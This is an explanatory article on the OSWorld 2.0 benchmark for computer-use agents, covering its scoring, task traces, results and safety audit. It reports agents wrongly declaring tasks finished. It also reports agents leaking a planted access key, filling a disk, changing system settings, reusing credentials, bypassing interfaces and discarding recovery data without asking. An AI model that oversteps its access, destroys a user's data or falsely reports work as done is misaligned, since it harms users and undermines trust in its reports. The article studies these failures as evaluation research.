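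$$\text{partial score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,c_{ij} \qquad\quad \text{completion rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j} c_{ij}$$

The completion rate counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. Epoch AI charts this rate, but some companies publish only the partial score, which is always at least as high.

Faulty checks add up in the same way. If each checkpoint wrongly rejected correct work 1% of the time, a perfect agent would pass about 76% of tasks. To prevent such errors, two people solved each task and several agents attempted it before the release. At least one fault remained, and Opus 4.7 lost points on a visa task because of it.

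There may be more scoring errors. In a study of four models' behavior, GPT-5.5 marked 31% to 43% of each model's runs as possibly involving a mismatch between the visible result and what the environment or evaluator recorded. The label also covers expired sessions and missing files, so a marked run wasn't necessarily scored wrongly. Still, the label is common enough to justify an independent audit like those of the first OSWorld.

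Model judges determine 11.53% of the total score, mostly through checks such as whether an edited image looks right. The judge in the main tests, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched human judgments on 98.5% of checkpoints.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the user has attended a conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the costs reimbursed. The instruction mentions receipts in the inbox, charges in the bank account and some extra material on the desktop. The reimbursement guidelines are already open. Yuan and colleagues trace one agent's attempt:

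1. By step 9, the agent has scrolled to the part of the guidelines that lists an account code for each type of expense and the documents to attach.
2. It then searches the inbox for receipts. One from Airbnb lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total, $2,353.99, which is the figure it needs.
3. At step 139, it opens an earlier expense report to find the user's employee number and cost center, which appear nowhere else.
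4. At step 249, it filters the bank transactions by "Travel" and compares the charges with the receipts.
5. At step 274, it runs a Python script that puts screenshots of the evidence into three documents.
6. From step 290, it fills in the form, and at step 492 it submits the claim.

The attempt earned a partial score of 0.76. The location for the daily allowance was wrong, and some images were missing from the attachments. The agent had only a few steps left before the limit, so it had little room for a final check.

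While the agent is working on the task, a new email arrives that changes the claim, so the agent has to notice it and recheck its earlier decisions. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, and the agent should ask about it before submitting. The published trace shows neither the email nor a question to the user, so it isn't clear how the agent handled either problem.

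A visa task shows more clearly how an agent can use the simulated user. After completing nine questionnaires, the agent noticed that the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000, but the program cost $18,000. It stopped at step 283 and asked for a new certificate. When one arrived, the agent asked a second question because the file was in a hidden folder under a random name and had the same account number and dates as the old one. These details may well come from how the benchmark delivers the file, but a careful assistant might have asked too. Weaker agents submitted the application without asking anything.

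Only six tasks test whether the agent asks when it should. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each completed one of the six, with partial scores of 52.0% and 43.1% respectively. The researchers treat this difference in scores as a sign that Opus 4.7 is better at judging when to ask, but six tasks are too few to establish that.

### New facts and moving targets

OSWorld 2.0 includes two kinds of change during a task. In a "dynamic environment", the facts change, for instance when a message arrives with new rules. In "streaming interaction", the screen changes between the agent's screenshot and its action.

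A purchase-order task is an example of the first. The agent has to fill in a form according to a manager's rules in TeamChat. While it reads other messages, notifications appear in the corner of the screen. One adds an exception for a camera, and a later one raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different approved supplier. These messages stay in the chat, so the agent can reread them at any time, unlike the vanishing messages in DynamicGUIBench.

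Agents still missed some mid-task changes. Opus 4.7 filled in the form without damaging it but overlooked a late approval for one purchase. MiniMax M3 missed the same approval and also changed a row it should have left alone. Yuan and colleagues found that once agents had built an early decision into their plans, they often did not fully correct it when later messages arrived.

In the main example of streaming interaction, the agent has to book a hotel suite, but a promotional pop-up keeps moving around the page. The agent sees the "Close" button in its screenshot, works out where to click, and misses because the pop-up has moved.

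The table gives partial scores and completion rates in percent.

| Tasks | Number | Opus 4.7: partial | Opus 4.7: completed | GPT-5.5: partial | GPT-5.5: completed | Sonnet 4.6: partial | Sonnet 4.6: completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facts change | 10 | 45.1 | 30.0 | 46.2 | 30.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 |
| Screen changes | 6 | 36.1 | 33.3 | 57.8 | 50.0 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| All | 108 | 49.1 | 13.9 | 49.5 | 13.0 | 41.5 | 8.3 |

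Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each completed three of the ten tasks with changing facts, a higher rate than on the benchmark as a whole. Ten tasks are too few to show that change makes tasks easier, but the result fits poorly with the researchers' statement that dynamic environments are among the lowest-scoring types of task. They say the same about tasks that require inferring unstated facts or keeping track of many items, yet Opus 4.7's partial scores on those (50.4% and 52.5%) are slightly above its average. Their evidence that agents handle hidden information poorly comes more from their reading of individual runs than from these scores.

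At least two of GPT-5.5's three successes on changing screens also don't show that it can click in time. It got past the moving pop-up by calling the website's internal functions, and it passed Chrome's dinosaur game by adding a script that read the picture and pressed the keys. Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up too, and the researchers classed the obstacle as handled. They describe some streaming tasks as "structurally impossible" for screenshot agents, but that seems too strong for the pop-up, even if aiming at the moving button rarely works.

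### The launch results

These are the main results with 500 steps. "Batched" agents could send several tool calls in one step.

| Agent | Completed (%) | Partial score (%) | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6 | 54.8 | 103 | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5 | 49.3 | 191 | $76.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2 | 48.9 | 161 | $33.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9 | 49.1 | 318 | $35.80 |
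| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0 | 49.5 | 95 | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3 | 41.5 | 253 | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6 | 22.3 | 327 | $2.40 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8 | 21.5 | 174 | $3.80 |

Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The second score amounts to about 22 tasks and has a margin of error of about eight points, so the model's lead over GPT-5.5 could be partly luck.

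Opus 4.8 earned full marks on 20.6% of tasks and averaged 54.8% overall, so it averaged only about 43% on the tasks it didn't complete. Some of those were surely near misses, but many were far from finished. Yuan and colleagues describe the remaining difficulty as a "last mile" between partial progress and completion, which makes the failures sound closer to success than they were.

Allowing more than 300 steps barely raised the completion rates of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which worked on the benchmark, also lists results with lower step limits. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Without batching, Opus 4.7 completed 4.6%, 13.0% and 13.9% at those limits, while its partial score rose from 20.3% to 39.8% and then 49.1%. Between 300 and 500 steps, its partial score rose by nine points, but it completed only about one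 more task.

Completion also fell as tasks got longer:

| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 (%) | Opus 4.7 (%) | Sonnet 4.6 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 14.3 |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For the two stronger models, the decline is gradual up to just over two hours and steep after that. The longest group has only 17 tasks, and a model with a 13% chance on each would fail them all about 9% of the time. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed only one task across the two longest groups, which is hard to explain by chance. This comparison didn't include Opus 4.8.

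Short tasks can be difficult for agents too. The published percentages imply that only nine tasks take a person less than half an hour. Agents averaged more than 70% of the points on one of these and less than 30% on four. The researchers attribute this difficulty to demands such as closing a moving pop-up or checking an edited video, which people can do easily but are hard for an agent that sees only occasional screenshots.

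### Finding and fixing mistakes

To see how agents spent their effort, the researchers divided the runs of five models into windows of five steps and sorted these into 15 activities. GPT-5.5 did the labeling for their behavior study, using written reports of the runs, and people checked its labels. The most common activities were:

- locating things on the screen (15.5%)
- working out how a tool behaves (13.8%)
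- extracting information (12.8%)
- carrying out actions (10.1%)
- verification (9.8%).

Recovery and repair together took less than 7% for every model. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair, while GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 spent close to 3% on each. MiniMax M3 spent the most, but less than 5% on either.

Yuan and colleagues describe this as the share of effort spent "detecting and repairing" errors. That is misleading, because the figure excludes verification, and checking one's work is a large part of detecting errors. With verification included, the share could be as high as about 17%.

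A low share also doesn't prove poor recovery, since an agent that makes few mistakes, or fixes them quickly, would spend little time on repairs. OSWorld 2.0 doesn't test recovery directly by starting agents just after a mistake and counting how often they recover, as AndroidFlux does on phones.

Labels for whole runs give more to go on. A run can have several, and these are the percentages of each model's 108 runs:

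| Label | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plausible result that doesn't meet the exact requirements | 85.2 | 84.3 | 89.8 | 95.4 |
| Stopped early or wrongly declared the task done | 83.3 | 79.6 | 77.8 | 75.0 |
| Repeated retries or checks without getting further | 56.5 | 90.7 | 81.5 | 95.4 |
| Ran out of steps or time | 0.9 | 24.1 | 12.0 | 31.5 |

GPT-5.5 stopped too soon in 90 runs and ran out of steps or time in one. It used an average of 95 of its 500 steps, so it had plenty left to check its work. These figures are the study's best evidence of skipped verification and explain why a higher limit didn't help GPT-5.5.

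This evidence has a weakness, though, because GPT-5.5 labeled the runs using reports that included the scores and so showed which runs had failed. The second label would fit almost any run that the agent chose to end and that missed a checkpoint, even if the agent had checked its work carefully and overlooked something.

The third row suggests that Opus 4.7 did often try to recover, but briefly and without much success. It got stuck in retries or repeated checks at some point in 91% of its runs, though this repetition took up very little of its total effort.

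Individual runs suggest two reasons why mistakes go uncorrected. Agents sometimes noticed a problem but didn't change their plan. They also lost details they had read hundreds of steps earlier, because they kept those details only in a compressed record of their own reasoning. In the expense claim, the agent had to remember details of the allowance and the attachments from when it read the guidelines near the start until it filled in the form near the end.

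### Side effects that don't affect the score

OSWorld 2.0 audits safety separately from task scores. On some tasks, it runs eight automatic checks for damage such as leaked passwords, corrupted documents, a full disk or weakened security settings. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a full score for completing a machine learning project and uploading the code to GitLab, but the code contained a secret access key that the researchers had planted. Sonnet 4.6 had seen the key but used it only to understand how the program ran. In another case, an agent noticed that the disk had about 398 MB free and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which left no space.

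The paper gives examples of failed checks but doesn't report how often agents failed them. It also describes a second audit, which covered all 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The agents extracted hidden data from a program or website in about 14% of these runs and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%.

| Behavior | GPT-5.5 (of 108 runs) | Opus 4.7 (of 108 runs) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extracted hidden data | 16 | 14 |
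| Bypassed the visible interface | 27 | 45 |
| – changed system settings | 6 | 35 |
| – forced programs to close | 11 | 12 |
| – reused login credentials | 7 | 5 |

The last three rows are among the forms of bypassing in the row above them, and one run can include several.

In a hotel-booking task, GPT-5.5 typed code into the browser's address bar, found the internal address that opens the checkout page and called it through the user's logged-in session. It got full marks. Whether this counts as unsafe is debatable, since the user got the right page and the instruction didn't forbid it. But doing the same on a real booking site could skip a warning or a confirmation.

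In a presentation task, GPT-5.5 force-closed LibreOffice five times while trying to fix a slide. When the program offered to recover the open document, GPT-5.5 discarded the recovery data and confirmed the choice without asking the user. On someone's own computer, that could have destroyed unsaved work in other documents too.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases on an internal test of computer-use safety, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. Those tasks were chosen to provoke misbehavior and aren't from OSWorld 2.0, so the figures can't be compared with the 14% and 33%.

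### Scores since the launch

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but no completion rate. The comparable launch figure is therefore 54.8%, not 20.6%. OpenAI's score also covers only the tasks that work without internet access, in a revised version of the benchmark from August.

Other results since June come from different versions and testers. Steel.dev collects many of them with notes on how each test was run, and the table combines these with figures from OpenAI and Snorkel AI.

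| Agent | Partial score (%) | Completed (%) | Conditions |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9 | 41.7 | August version, with tasks and grading modified |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.7 | 44.3 | Higher of Snorkel AI's two maximum-effort results |
| Simular Sai | 73.0 | 28.3 | Tested by its developer |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6 | – | August version, offline tasks |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5 | – | August version, offline tasks |
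| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2 | – | August version, offline tasks, official settings |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2 | – | August version, offline tasks, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3 | 31.4 | Lower of Snorkel AI's two maximum-effort results |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8 | 20.6 | June version |

Results for Opus 5 show how much the test conditions matter. Snorkel AI lists ten, at effort levels from low to maximum. The two at maximum effort differ by 13 points in completion, although both used batched tool calls. A third pair of figures, a partial score of 75.4% and a completion rate of 39.6%, comes from Anthropic's own table, reproduced by Vellum, an AI software company. The differences between the leading models are no larger than these differences between results for Opus 5. The fairest available comparison is probably on the offline tasks under official settings, where GPT-6 Astra leads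 Opus 5 by 2.4 points.

The two measures can also rank agents differently. Sai has a higher partial score but a lower completion rate than the lower of Opus 5's two maximum-effort results. Completion matters more to someone who wants a finished expense claim, while partial scores are more useful for measuring progress on tasks that no agent completes.

Agents have also become faster. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's time is less than half the median human time of 1.6 hours, although the human estimate covers all 108 tasks and assumes that the person finishes them.

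The best agents can now finish roughly 30% to 45% of these workflows, up from about 20% in June. On the tasks it didn't complete, Opus 5's best result works out to about 60% of the points, compared with 43% for Opus 4.8 at launch. A typical failed attempt still leaves a substantial part of the task undone.

Developers say they have reduced some of the failures that Yuan and colleagues described. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can take in new requirements partway through a task without losing track of the original request, and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished. Both statements come from the companies' own tests. The leaderboards don't separate scores by task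 length or type of change, so readers can't tell from them whether the newer agents notice a message that arrives mid-task, or finish the workflows of nearly three hours or more that every model failed in the June comparison.
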